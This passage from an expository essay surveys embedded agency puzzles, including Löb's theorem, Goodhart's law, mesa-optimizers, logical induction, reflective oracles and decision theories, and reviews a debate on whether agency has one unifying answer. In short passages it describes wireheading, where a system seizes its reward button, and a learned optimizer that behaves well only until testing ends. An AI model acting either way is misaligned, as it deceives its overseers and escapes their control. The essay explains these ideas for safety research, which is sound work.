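3. It could get from one to the other with the statement "if A is provable, then A".
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove that statement only if it can already prove A.

So the machine has to obtain the proof and check it line by line, even though it can already tell how the check will turn out. The same problem arises with its own future work if it can show that a proof of A exists but the proof is too long to write out.

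An easy patch for a single statement is to let the machine act on "A is provable" as well as on A. Weaver shows that this isn't enough. Let A(n) be the statement that the number n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1. The system can prove that each A(n) is provable. But it cannot prove that A(n) holds for every n, because that would amount to proving its own consistency, which Gödel showed no consistent system of this kind can do. A machine that has to establish a general rule before acting can therefore remain stuck.

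*A simple model of the Löbstacle* shows how this could lead an agent to a worse outcome. A series of agents each choose to continue, quit or explode. Quitting yields 0 and exploding yields −10. Continuing yields 1/2 for the first agent, 1/4 for the second and so on, plus whatever the next agent's choice yields, so the first agent gets 1 in total if every agent continues. Each agent uses ordinary arithmetic to look for proofs about its payoffs. Suppose the next agent begins by checking for a proof that exploding would yield more than −10. If arithmetic were inconsistent, that agent would find one, since an inconsistent system proves everything, and would explode. Arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so the current agent can't rule this out and quits, even though the next agent would not in fact have exploded.

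If each agent instead checks the option of continuing first, with a suitable target, Löb's theorem leads to a proof that all of them will continue. Whether the theorem creates or blocks trust therefore depends on the order in which the agents look for proofs, which makes it a fragile basis for trust.

An agent can prove more about a successor that uses a weaker proof system, but then each generation must be a weaker reasoner than the last. If agents trust their future selves without proof, they risk the procrastination paradox, in which an agent puts off a task forever because it is always sure it will do the task later. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* objects that any agent that acts on its own proofs must already believe, from outside its system, that the system is sound, and can extend that belief to other agents' systems.

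### Goodhart's law

Even a helper whose reasoning is sound may pursue the wrong thing. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it to control something. Demski and Garrabrant place this under delegation, because an agent that can't say exactly what it wants has to give its helper a proxy. They distinguish four ways in which a proxy can fail, and choosing basketball players by height can illustrate most of them:

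- **Regressional:** height is only loosely related to skill, so the tallest players will usually be less skilled than their height suggests.
- **Extremal:** the relation may break down at the extremes. Some of the very tallest people have medical conditions that make it hard to run.
- **Causal:** raising the proxy need not raise what it stands for. Thick soles make a player taller but no better.
- **Adversarial:** players who know the rule can cheat when someone measures them.

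The first kind is the easiest to correct. Suppose skill varies with a standard deviation of 1 point, and a faulty test adds or subtracts 10 points at random. Anyone who picks the highest scorer will overestimate that person by 10 points. Because hardly anybody is really 10 points above average, someone who knows about the fault can almost always tell which way a score is wrong, correct the scores, and then choose. But this requires the right model of the fault, so it again depends on realizability.

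None of these failures requires an embedded agent. Alexei could choose his team by height in a football game and be just as disappointed. Embeddedness matters more when the agent can tamper with the measure itself. If programmers reward a system by pressing a button, the system may get more reward by seizing the button than by doing what the programmers want. AI researchers call this wireheading, and it is possible because the button is an object in the world and the system's input channel is not protected.

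### Searches that produce new aims

The last group is about an agent's own parts. When people don't know how to solve a problem directly, they often search through a huge range of possible solutions and keep whatever scores well. For example, it is easier to write a program that finds a good translation system than to write the translation system itself. If the range is rich enough, some of the solutions may be programs that search for ways to reach a goal. Demski and Garrabrant call the original search the base optimizer, and they call any searching program it finds a mesa-optimizer.

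A base optimizer and the program it selects can have different aims. Suppose the base optimizer selects for good pizza. It tests candidates only on the cases it has, so a program that aims for well-kneaded dough will pass if well-kneaded dough makes good pizza in those cases. In a kitchen where it doesn't, the program will still aim for well-kneaded dough. Similarly, evolution selected organisms for reproducing, and the results include people who care about music and justice. A program that understood the selection process might even behave well on purpose until the tests were over.

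Suppose we want to test whether a program will always print 1. We can't understand its code, and a single 0 would be a catastrophe. Among all programs of a given length that eventually print a 0, one takes the longest to do so. As the length increases, that longest wait grows faster than any function a computer could calculate. If we set the testing time by a fixed formula, however generous, we will therefore sometimes stop too early. Using the average wait for programs of the same length doesn't help, because the longest wait is large enough to dominate the average.

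Demski and Garrabrant attribute these conflicts to an agent being made of parts, since no single act of thinking can solve a problem. This explanation fits an agent whose own thoughts start to undermine it. But much of the trouble comes from choosing programs by their results without understanding them, and a company testing software from outside can do that just as easily.

### Which puzzles share more than a label?

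The table separates the features of embeddedness from the arguments. "Limited" means that the agent has finite memory and time.

| Puzzle | Feature mainly responsible | What the argument depends on | Would a limited agent outside its world face it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-and-ten | Reasoning about itself | Löb's theorem, in the version with proofs | Yes, if it knew its own program |
| Newcomb's problem | No fixed output channel | Evidence and causes giving different advice | No |
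| True world not among the hypotheses | Smaller than the world | Failure of realizability | Yes |
| Logical uncertainty | Smaller than the world | Limits on what programs can decide | Yes |
| Trusting a successor | Reasoning about its own system | Löb's theorem | Yes, if the successor used the same system |
| Goodhart's law | None for most kinds, no protected input for wireheading | Selection by an imperfect measure | Yes, except for wireheading |
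| Searches that produce new aims | Made of parts | Selection by limited tests | Yes |

The case for grouping puzzles together is strongest for the five-and-ten problem and the problem of trusting a successor, which both involve Löb's theorem. MIRI's *New report* (2015) quotes Patrick LaVictoire's explanation that the theorem illustrates the basic self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe. But in the five-and-ten problem the theorem lets the agent prove something we wish it couldn't, while in the trust problem it prevents the agent from proving something we wish it could.

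An agent can also avoid one of these puzzles and still face another. Fallenstein's *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* compares an agent that looks for the best action with Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agents, which only need a proof that their action will achieve a fixed goal. Those agents never consider what would have happened if they had acted differently, so spurious proofs about other actions can't affect their choice, but they still can't prove that their own system is sound. An agent that departs from a fallback option only for something provably better is vulnerable to spurious proofs, because it has to compare two actions.

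Löb's theorem applies even to agents with no physical world or memory limits. Ahrenbach shows that it causes trouble for the standard logics of knowledge that philosophers and game theorists use to model idealised reasoners. These logics assume that whatever an agent knows is true, and that the agent knows this. If the agent can also form sentences about its own knowledge, as people can, Löb's theorem implies that it knows everything, including contradictions. The two puzzles therefore seem to share a source in self-reference in formal reasoning, which is narrower than embeddedness in one way and broader in another.

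Trolling and the program that may one day print a 0 are both more distantly related to the halting problem. Realizability links the world-model puzzles to Goodhart's law more loosely. The usual remedies depend on this assumption, but an embedded agent can't count on it.

*Humans Are Embedded Agents Too* describes nine difficulties in working out what people value, such as people wanting different things when drunk. It attributes them all to embeddedness and argues that researchers should work close to their common source instead of fixing each one separately. A reader replied that all nine could equally be questions about what a word means, such as "human", "choice" or "values". The essay's author agreed that the reader had found the right problems but thought it misleading to describe them that way. Since at least two themes fit the whole list, the fit with embeddedness is weak evidence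 that embeddedness is the source.

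## Has any one idea already settled several of the agency puzzles?

One way to test whether the agency puzzles have a common source is to check if a solution to one also works on others. Researchers have published at least five proposals since 2015 that are broad enough for this test, and none settles most of the puzzles. However, two of them share the idea of answering with a probability when both "yes" and "no" would lead to a contradiction. This idea works whenever a prediction can affect the thing predicted.

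### A market in mathematical statements

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. The method works like a stock market with a share for every statement. A share pays $1 if its statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents means a probability of 70 per cent. A slow but reliable process, such as a community of mathematicians, publishes new theorems every day. The reasoner sets the prices, and traders look for mistakes in them.

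A trader exploits the market if its potential losses are limited and its potential gains are unlimited. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 100, the trader has risked at most $50 by then. From that day on, every share it buys for 50 cents is certain to be worth $1, so its profit grows without limit.

A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no efficiently computable trader can exploit. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it needs to work out its orders for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

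This is a weaker form of an old standard. Frank Ramsey and the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti defended ordinary probability theory by arguing that a rational person should never offer odds that guarantee a bookmaker a profit. But a bookmaker who knows one more theorem than you do can always make such a profit, so by this standard anyone who has not worked out all of mathematics is irrational. Garrabrant and colleagues require protection only from bookmakers with limited computing power.

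They also showed how to build a logical inductor. Each day the program combines a growing list of traders into one large trader, then looks for prices at which that trader can gain almost nothing. Such prices always exist because traders must change their orders gradually as prices change. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must therefore do neither at some price in between.

Many useful properties follow:

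- **Settled beliefs.** Every price approaches a limit. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy low and sell high, and earn at least 20 cents each time. So nobody can troll a logical inductor for ever by showing it carefully chosen theorems.
- **Learning ahead of proof.** Suppose a program takes longer and longer to run but always outputs 0, 1 or 2. The inductor eventually becomes confident that the nth output will be one of these by day n, even if the program would need centuries to produce it.
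- **Sensible guesses.** If the late digits of π are as unpredictable as they look, the probability that a late digit is 7 approaches 10 per cent.
- **Trust in its own future.** Its estimate of a quantity today comes to match its estimate of what it will think later.

The inductor can also handle statements about its own prices, such as "The price of this sentence on day n is below 80 cents". Traders buy the sentence if its price is below 80 cents, since it is then true, and sell it otherwise, since it is then false. As n grows, the price gets so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can tell whether it will be below 80 cents.

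### How much logical induction unifies

Garrabrant and colleagues listed seventeen properties people had wanted from a reasoner who is uncertain about logic. They designed their program to meet only two, that a computer can run it and that nobody can exploit it in practice, and ten more followed. It is impressive that one criterion implies all ten, because several of them go back to different philosophers and mathematicians of the 1950s and 1960s who were not trying to support this theory. Within the study of logical uncertainty, this is close to a single insight.

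Some of the five that remain are important. One, that confidence in a general law should approach certainty as the reasoner sees more of its instances, can't be combined with the others. Another is efficiency, but the program is extremely slow, and nobody can calculate how long it will take to learn a given pattern. The inductor also has no way to decide what to think about, so it can't concentrate on the questions that matter for a decision.

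For the puzzles about agency, the most important gap in logical induction concerns things that will not happen. As an agent becomes sure that it will take the $10, the price of "I take the $5" falls towards zero. The agent's expected payoff from taking the $5 is then a ratio of two tiny prices. The logical induction criterion does not guarantee that this ratio is sensible, so logical induction doesn't solve the five-and-ten problem.

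Logical induction helps more with trust. The machine in Weaver's example was stuck because it could not prove its own system consistent. For any limit one can compute, a logical inductor learns to expect that a proof of a contradiction in arithmetic would have to be longer. It never becomes certain that arithmetic is consistent, but an agent that acts on probabilities may not need certainty. However, the inductor's trust covers only its own later beliefs about mathematics, not everything a successor might do.

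Logical induction also eases the problem of the true world being missing from the agent's hypotheses. A trader can profit without a theory of the world. For example, it can exploit the fact that the prices of a statement and its negation add up to 90 cents, even if it can't interpret the statement. The market can therefore correct mistakes one at a time, without choosing between complete theories.

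### Agents that predict one another

In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs, and each can predict the other's choice. If the first is going to show heads, the second will show tails, but then the first should have shown tails, so no pair of choices is stable. If each program tries to simulate the other, neither finishes.

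*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids the contradiction with an imaginary device called an oracle. A program can query the oracle on whether a given program M, which may itself query the oracle, will output 1 with a probability greater than p. The oracle must return "yes" if the probability is greater than p and "no" if it is smaller. If it is exactly p, the oracle may return either answer at random.

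Now write a program that asks whether it will output 1 with a probability above one half, then does the opposite of what the oracle predicts:

1. If the probability were above one half, the oracle would say "yes" and the program would always output 0.
2. If it were below one half, the oracle would say "no" and the program would always output 1.
3. So the probability must be exactly one half, and the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin.

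Using probabilities instead of just 0 and 1 is a way around Lawvere's theorem. Swapping 0 and 1 has no fixed point, but the corresponding rule for probabilities turns p into 1 − p, which leaves one half unchanged. Logical inductors use the same method when they price a sentence about its own price. Garrabrant and colleagues suspect that it is a general way for limited reasoners to avoid the paradoxes of self-reference.

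An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions. Let u₁ and u₀ be the values of their outcomes on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent asks the oracle about a program that outputs 1 with probability

(u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2,

and takes action 1 if the oracle says that this is above one half. If $10 has the value 1 and $5 has the value 0.5, the probability for taking the $10 is (1 − 0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75, so the agent takes it.

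The agent gets the five-and-ten problem right without searching for proofs, so it avoids the error that arises through Löb's theorem. But Fallenstein and colleagues give the agent a program that specifies what each action would cause, including the actions it never takes. The difficulty in the five-and-ten problem was how an agent could work that out for itself. The agent also follows causal decision theory, choosing actions only by their effects, so it would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

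The oracle works better for games. Agents that use it always reach a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the others'. In matching pennies, each player chooses heads or tails with equal probability. Game theorists usually have to list the players separately from the rest of the situation, but here the other players are ordinary parts of the environment, as they would be for an embedded agent.

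### A grain of truth

Those agents already know how their opponents work. In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who have to learn this from experience. They showed that such players will come close to a Nash equilibrium in a repeated game if each starts by giving some probability, a "grain of truth", to what the others actually do. The hard part is finding a large set of strategies that includes the best replies for a player who is unsure which strategies from that set the others are using.

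A Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the things it considers possible. The repeated prisoner's dilemma illustrates this. In a single round, each player always does better by defecting, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the only strategies in the repeated game are to cooperate until a certain round, or until the other player defects, and then defect from then on. The best reply to any mixture of these strategies is also of this kind. But if we add tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best reply may fall outside the set.

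Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, used reflective oracles to build a set that contains both every strategy a computer could follow and the best replies of Bayesian agents. They also showed that a computer can approximate a suitable oracle through successive guesses that approach the right answers, although nobody can tell at any moment how close the guesses are.

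The set is not enough by itself if the players don't know what game they are in. In one example, the first player repeats heads, heads, tails forever and the second always shows heads, so the second wins only a third of the time. The second player could win every round by repeating tails, tails, heads. It never tries this because its initial beliefs make it almost certain that any change would bring a reward of zero forever, so it never finds out that those beliefs are wrong.

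Thompson sampling avoids this trap. The agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by current probability, acts for a while as if it were true, then picks again, so it explores enough to learn. Leike and colleagues proved that such agents come arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium in any computable environment.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with the 2016 paper, reports that the earlier paper did not correctly state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. It supplies one for Bayesian players who know which repeated game they are playing. It also constructs an agent that is uncertain about its own strategy, chooses each move by predicting what it will do afterwards, and has consistent beliefs about itself.

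Earlier theorems had seemed to rule out such results. One, by John Nachbar, assumes that every random strategy in the set has a deterministic counterpart that always picks moves the random one is reasonably likely to make. The new set contains random strategies without such a counterpart. Another, by Dean Foster and Peyton Young, adds a small random amount to every payoff, so that players are almost never exactly indifferent between two moves and have no reason to choose at random. Wyeth and colleagues answer that their set doesn't allow arbitrary changes to payoffs, and that the oracle can make the values of two moves exactly equal. This answer is valid, but it suggests that the equilibrium is very fragile.

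### What the oracle leaves out

Reflective oracles partly solve the problem of an agent whose hypotheses don't include the true world. Since no computer can run AIXI, its hypotheses don't include a world containing a second AIXI. With an oracle, agents and worlds are equally hard to compute, so an agent can consider worlds that contain agents as powerful as itself. But such an agent, unlike Emmy, can work out everything it wants to know.

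In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call the version of AIXI with an oracle an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. But they consider its unlimited computing power a serious limitation, because it leaves unclear how such an agent would improve itself.

Their paper also tests a more obvious idea, letting AIXI treat its own actions as part of the world. This "joint AIXI" looks for programs that could have produced its whole history of actions and observations. Even in a very simple world, where each observation copies the last action, joint AIXI can keep failing to become confident that the next observation will be a copy if an adversary picks the actions. Nobody knows whether its own choices could form such a sequence. Rescaling its probabilities so that they add up to 1 solves the problem in worlds without chance,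 but whether it does so in worlds with chance is still open.

At the other extreme, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed in 2012 to treat an agent as just a string of bits inside the program that runs the universe. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives agents a single set of beliefs about themselves and their surroundings, but its first results assume that those beliefs already contain a grain of truth. It is therefore fairly easy to model an agent as part of its world, but harder to show that the agent can still learn.

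A deeper worry applies to both reflective oracles and logical inductors. A commenter under John Wentworth's essay *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* calls reflective oracles "basically unrealistic" and suggests that they may treat two different things as probability. One is ordinary uncertainty about a fact. The other arises when a fact depends on what an agent believes about it, so the agent has to treat it as random. If these are different, the trick removes the contradiction without settling what an embedded agent should believe.

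### Choosing the output of a function

Two calculators of the same model show the same answer to 7 × 8 because they compute the same function, although neither causes the other's answer. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) applies this to choices. An agent should regard its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask, "Which output of this very function would yield the best outcome?"

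In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has in effect already computed your decision function. If that function outputs "take one box", then you take one box and the predictor has very probably filled it. So functional decision theory recommends taking one box, as does evidential decision theory, which treats an action as evidence about the world.

The theories also differ on two other cases. In the smoking lesion problem, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. Smoking is then evidence of cancer without causing it. The lesion doesn't compute your decision, so functional decision theory gives no reason to abstain. In Parfit's hitchhiker, you are dying in a desert. A driver who is good at reading people will take you to town only if you will pay $1,000 on arrival. Once you are in town, paying gains you nothing, so followers of either older theory would not pay,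 and the driver leaves them behind.

| Problem | Causal theory | Evidential theory | Functional theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes | Take one box | Take one box |
| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Abstain | Smoke |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | Refuse to pay | Refuse to pay | Pay |

(Some defenders of evidential decision theory deny that it advises people to abstain.)

The theory's main gap is that it needs logical counterfactuals, statements about what would be true if a mathematical fact were different. If your function in fact outputs "one box", judging the alternative means imagining that the same function outputs "both boxes", which is as impossible as 7 × 8 being 57. It is unclear which other mathematical facts should change along with it, and ordinary logic doesn't settle this because it lets anything follow from an impossibility.

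People do seem able to reason about such cases. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that in 1993 a mathematician could have explained that if Fermat's last theorem were false, certain unusual elliptic curves would exist. This still seems a better answer than "then 1 = 2", even though the theorem turned out to be true. Nobody yet has a satisfactory general account of why.

The five-and-ten problem shows what can happen when an agent uses provable "if" statements instead of logical counterfactuals. Functional decision theory therefore can't give complete instructions for Newcomb's problem until someone solves the difficulty behind the five-and-ten problem. A good theory of logical counterfactuals would help with both puzzles, which is some evidence that they are connected.

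Philosophers have also objected to functional decision theory's recommendations. In 2019 William MacAskill described a case called Bomb. You must take one of two boxes. The right-hand box costs $100. The left-hand box is free, but a predictor put a bomb in it if she predicted you would take the right-hand one. She is wrong only once in a trillion trillion times. She has left a note saying that she predicted "right", and you can see the bomb. The theory recommends the left-hand box, even though the bomb will kill you.

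Defenders reply that people who would take the left-hand box almost never face a bomb, and they save $100. But that is true only before the prediction, and you are choosing after it. People disagree about Newcomb's problem over much the same question, whether to judge a choice by how well people who would make it do overall or by what it achieves now, so the case is unlikely to change anyone's mind. MacAskill's other objection seems harder to answer. Whether a physical object computes a particular function often depends on how we interpret its output, so there may be no fact about whether the predictor ran your function or only something similar.

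Wolfgang Schwarz had made another objection in 2018. Suppose that having children would make you miserable, that you prefer a miserable life to none, and that your father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If following the theory meant not having children, you would probably not exist. So under the theory you should have them, although your decision can't affect whether you were born.

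### Planning for the worst

Alexander Appel and Vanessa Kosoy introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020 for agents that can't describe the whole world. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis assigns a probability to everything the agent might observe. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and it can leave open whatever the agent can't model.

Suppose every odd-numbered flip of a coin lands heads, while the even-numbered flips follow a pattern too complicated for the agent. Its hypothesis can be the set of all distributions in which the odd-numbered flips land heads. The agent then chooses the policy π with the best worst case:

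the largest value, over all π, of the smallest value, over all P in the set, of the expected payoff of π under P.

Suppose this agent can pay $1 for a bet that returns $2 if the next flip lands heads. It accepts before an odd-numbered flip, when even the worst case is a gain of $1, and declines before an even-numbered flip, when the worst case is a loss of $1. It can use what it knows about part of the world without assuming it understands the rest. It still needs the truth to lie within one of its sets, but this is a much weaker requirement than having a complete and correct model.

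The method also gives an answer to Newcomb's problem. Assume a perfect predictor, and put two worlds in the set, one for each prediction. Appel and Kosoy add a rule that the agent gets an infinite reward if its action ever contradicts the prediction:

- If it takes one box, it gets $1,000,000 in the first world and an infinite reward in the second, so the worst case is $1,000,000.
- If it takes both, it gets an infinite reward in the first world and $1,000 in the second, so the worst case is $1,000.

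The agent takes one box. It never receives the infinite reward, which serves only to make it disregard worlds in which the predictor is wrong. This is ingenious, but it looks more like a way to get the intended answer than an explanation of why that answer is right. As with reflective oracles, the hypotheses already specify what would follow from each policy, so the agent avoids the five-and-ten problem without solving it.

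The drawback of worst-case planning is that its results depend heavily on which sets of possible worlds the agent starts with. If a set is too wide, it may contain a world in which every action ends equally badly, and the agent then has no reason to prefer one action to another. If it is too narrow, it may leave out the true world. But if the set includes a world that responds to the agent's predictions by making them false, the agent can do no worse there than the worst case it already planned for.

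In 2021 Kosoy extended the theory to agents that have no fixed boundary with the world, in a version called infra-Bayesian physicalism. Its hypotheses cover the results of computations as well as physical facts. Such an agent can never prefer that a computation not take place, which is hard to reconcile with wanting to prevent suffering if computations can produce suffering. Work on the original theory continues, and *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) compares agents based on it with standard learning agents.

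### Abstraction as the common root

Wentworth's is the only one of these proposals that directly claims to have found the source of the whole cluster. *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* argues that the problems of embedded agents mostly reduce to problems of abstraction, and that solutions will probably "drop out naturally" once we understand abstraction. Abstraction means throwing away information while keeping enough to answer certain questions. A street map of New York leaves out the potholes and water mains, but you can still use it to find Times Square. Temperature and pressure similarly describe a gas without tracking each molecule.

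Wentworth applies this to all four groups of problems:

- **Models of the world:** An agent smaller than its world has to discard information, so it needs to know which questions its model can still answer.
- **Decisions:** The agent needs a causal model in which it can recognise itself, and what would happen in the model if it acted differently has to match what would happen in the world.
- **Self-improvement:** An agent that replaces its model has to translate its goals into the new one.
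- **Parts of an agent:** The agent has to recognise other makers of models inside the world, including inside itself. It has to do this by computation, without help from oracles.

This is a list of what a theory would have to do, and Wentworth presents it as an intuition rather than a proof. It also excludes some problems, such as how an agent should treat copies of itself, which is left to decision theory. The list is so broad that nearly any problem about reasoning would fit it.

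Self-reference is another difficulty. If a traffic map sends everyone down an empty street, the street fills up. Wentworth suggests that the map could recommend different routes at random, and expects a theory of ordinary maps to show what such a map should aim for. The commenter who criticised reflective oracles doubts this, because many tempting simplifications work only without self-reference, so a theory that leaves it out may have to be rebuilt from the start to include it.

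A later paper, *Natural Latents* (2025), gives a precise result about translation between models. It studies hidden variables that different agents can be sure of having in common. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times in the morning and 1,000 times in the afternoon. Once you know the bias, knowing the morning's results doesn't help you predict the afternoon's. You can also estimate the bias closely from either batch alone. A variable with both properties is a natural latent. With only three flips in each batch, the bias would not be one, because you couldn't estimate it closely from a single batch.

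Now suppose another agent makes the same predictions but explains the link between the two batches with a different variable, B. In the ideal case, where each batch fixes the bias exactly, B must contain the bias:

1. Once we know B, the two batches are independent of each other.
2. Each batch still fixes the bias, so both have to give the same value.
3. Two independent things can be certain to agree on a value only if it is already settled.
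4. So B settles the bias, and the first agent's concept has a translation in the second agent's terms.

*Natural Latents* shows that the two properties are necessary and sufficient for this guarantee. The agents still have to find out which of their words correspond. The result should help an agent keep its goals when it changes its model, as long as those goals concern variables of this kind. It doesn't cover models that affect what they describe, and the paper calls its conditions "a first step".

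### Which proposals reach which puzzles

In the table, "settled" means someone has proved a result that removes the puzzle, even if only for an idealised agent. "Partly" means the proposal covers some cases or depends on something unexplained. A proposal that only describes what a solution would need counts as leaving the puzzle untouched. The table groups work on the grain of truth under reflective oracles, and natural latents under abstraction.

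| Puzzle | Logical induction | Reflective oracles | Functional decision theory | Infra-Bayesianism | Abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-and-ten | Untouched | Partly | Untouched | Partly | Untouched |
| Newcomb's problem | Untouched | Untouched | Partly | Partly | Untouched |
| True world not among the hypotheses | Partly | Partly | Untouched | Partly | Partly |
| Worlds that react to predictions | Settled | Settled | Untouched | Partly | Untouched |
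| Trolling | Settled | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
| Other uncertainty about logic | Partly | Untouched | Untouched | Partly | Untouched |
| Trusting a successor | Partly | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
| Goodhart's law | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
| Searches that produce new aims | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |

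## How likely is it that the agency puzzles have one findable answer?

Each proposal so far has addressed only a few of the agency puzzles. Either nobody has found the one deep insight yet, or there isn't one. Researchers who know the puzzles well disagree about which is true, largely because they disagree about what kind of subject agency is.

### Is agency like life?

On 17 February 2026 Cole Wyeth, who worked with Hutter on the recent papers about AIXI, published *We are confused about agency*. The title is a common saying among people who study agents in MIRI's tradition. It means that people lack even the right concepts for discussing agency, which is worse than lacking answers. Wyeth thought it about 65 per cent likely that the saying wrongly describes what people know.

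Wyeth suggested that agency is more like life. Living things evolve, most or all carry genetic information in DNA, and thermodynamics limits what they can do. But they also use many separate mechanisms, and a biologist who understands photosynthesis still has to find out how nerves work. Agency may likewise have a few general principles and many mechanisms that nobody can derive from them.

If one concept would dissolve most of the puzzles, then people who lack it are confused. So someone who shares Wyeth's 65 per cent should put the probability that such a concept exists at 35 per cent at most, and probably much lower, because people can be confused about several unrelated things.

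A commenter, apparently Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-wrote *Logical Induction*, granted that life might be the best comparison but drew the opposite lesson. Biologists before Darwin already had Linnaeus's orderly classification of species, and couldn't have known which concepts they lacked. Even in 1900, they didn't know that genes regulate one another in networks.

Wyeth replied that biology before Darwin lacked a good answer to a central question, where species come from, and that the theory of agents is probably more formal and unified than biology was in 1800. Wyeth wondered whether Lamarck's mistaken theory of evolution would also have counted as well developed by this standard, but thought people could have made that mistake only briefly because Lamarck and Darwin were contemporaries. However, Lamarck published his theory in 1809, fifty years before *On the Origin of Species*, so people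 could have made that mistake for a whole working lifetime.

An insight about agency could also be as important as Darwin's and still leave half the puzzles unsolved. Natural selection explained why organisms suit their surroundings and why species resemble one another, but biologists needed other ideas to explain how parents pass on their traits and how an egg becomes an animal.

### Is agency like space and time?

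Another commenter, apparently the AI researcher Richard Ngo, objected that Wyeth had misread the saying. In the standard theory of rational choice, an agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The commenter took the saying to mean that this theory has anomalies that point to a much better one, as anomalies in physics did before Einstein. Physicists of that time could also have said that many successful equations used space and time, but they would have been wrong to conclude that their concepts of space and time were sound.

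Wyeth answered that relativity began with a specific problem, that everyone measures the same speed of light however they are moving, rather than with general confusion about time. A third person pointed out that Einstein's thought experiments about synchronising clocks look very much like philosophy from first principles. Both descriptions seem fair, since Einstein learned from the anomaly which concept to question.

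The physics of 1900 is a poor precedent for a single answer. Kelvin identified two problems with it, and relativity solved only one of them. Anomalies in expected utility theory are some evidence that a better theory exists, but a single theory need not explain them all.

The two sides disagree less in practice than they seem to, since both would start from particular problems. The commenter would choose the clearest anomalies, as clues to a new theory, while Wyeth would choose the problems that matter most for making AI safe, such as how one system can reliably let another correct it. Wyeth made an exception for Kosoy and Appel, the inventors of infra-Bayesianism, who tackle the subject as a whole and, in Wyeth's opinion, do it well enough to continue.

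### Must a theory of limited agents be elegant?

Wyeth thinks the standard theory works quite well for ideal agents, which have unlimited time and memory, and doesn't expect a clean theory for limited ones. One reply appealed to the correspondence principle, by which a new theory has to agree with the old one wherever the old one works. Special relativity passes this test. It predicts that a moving clock runs slow, but at the Earth's speed of 30 kilometres a second the factor is only 1.000000005, compared with exactly 1 in Newton's physics. Similarly, a correct theory of limited agents should turn into the theory of ideal ones as the agents' time and memory grow without limit.

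Wyeth answered that if there is a clean theory of limited agents, it must have the right limit, but that this doesn't prove there is one. For example, a leaf in a vacuum falls ½gt² metres in t seconds, and as the air gets thinner its motion approaches that rule, but nobody has a simple formula for how a leaf flutters down through ordinary air. The person who had raised the principle said it was an illustration and not a proof, and that the real disagreement was about prior probabilities, which seems right.

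Wyeth's own prior comes partly from computer science, as an example from an earlier debate illustrates. The schoolbook method of multiplying two n × n tables of numbers takes about n³ steps. Faster methods need only about n to the power 2.8 or 2.4, but they are progressively more complicated. If reasoning works like this, the best possible reasoner with a given amount of time may have no short description. But the simple method is enough for someone content with reasonable speed, so there could be an elegant theory of good reasoning even if there is none of the best possible reasoning.

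Some of the puzzles suggest that the ideal theory is itself flawed, contrary to another assumption both sides share. The five-and-ten problem arises even for a reasoner with unlimited time to look for proofs, and Löb's theorem restricts trust between successors no matter how much memory they have. A theory of limited agents that became today's ideal theory once the limits were removed would inherit these problems.

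*AIXI Agent foundations*, a series of essays by Wyeth, proposes stating AIXI's supposed limitations precisely within the theory of AIXI. Wyeth expects that researchers can repair many of them there, and that others never arise in practice. If so, many separate repairs to an old framework could make the missing insight unnecessary.

### Momentum or fitness

A similar dispute began in September 2018. *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page about it, credits Ngo with the name "realism about rationality" for the view that intelligence is more like momentum than like fitness. Momentum is always mass times velocity. Fitness is essential to biology, but no simple equation gives it, because it depends on the whole organism and its environment. Ngo thought at the time that intelligence was more like fitness, so he doubted that mathematical work on ideal agents would achieve much.

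Demski replied that the comparison with fitness suited MIRI well enough. The theory of evolution explains a great deal using a quantity that nobody can calculate exactly, and a similar theory of agents would be well worth having. In *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux*, riceissa (2020) quotes another comment by Demski: "I don't think there's a true rationality out there in the world". (HRAD, or "highly reliable agent design", is MIRI's name for much of this research.) So Demski, one of the two main writers of the embedded agency series, wasn't counting on a neat final theory.

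The AI researcher Rohin Shah had a different objection, which the wiki page sets out as three premises:

1. It is very hard to use an imprecise theory to build something two or more levels above it, as when engineers build one layer of a system on top of another.
2. Real AI systems of human-level generality would be at least two levels above any mathematical theory of embedded reasoning.
3. Such theories will always be fairly imprecise.

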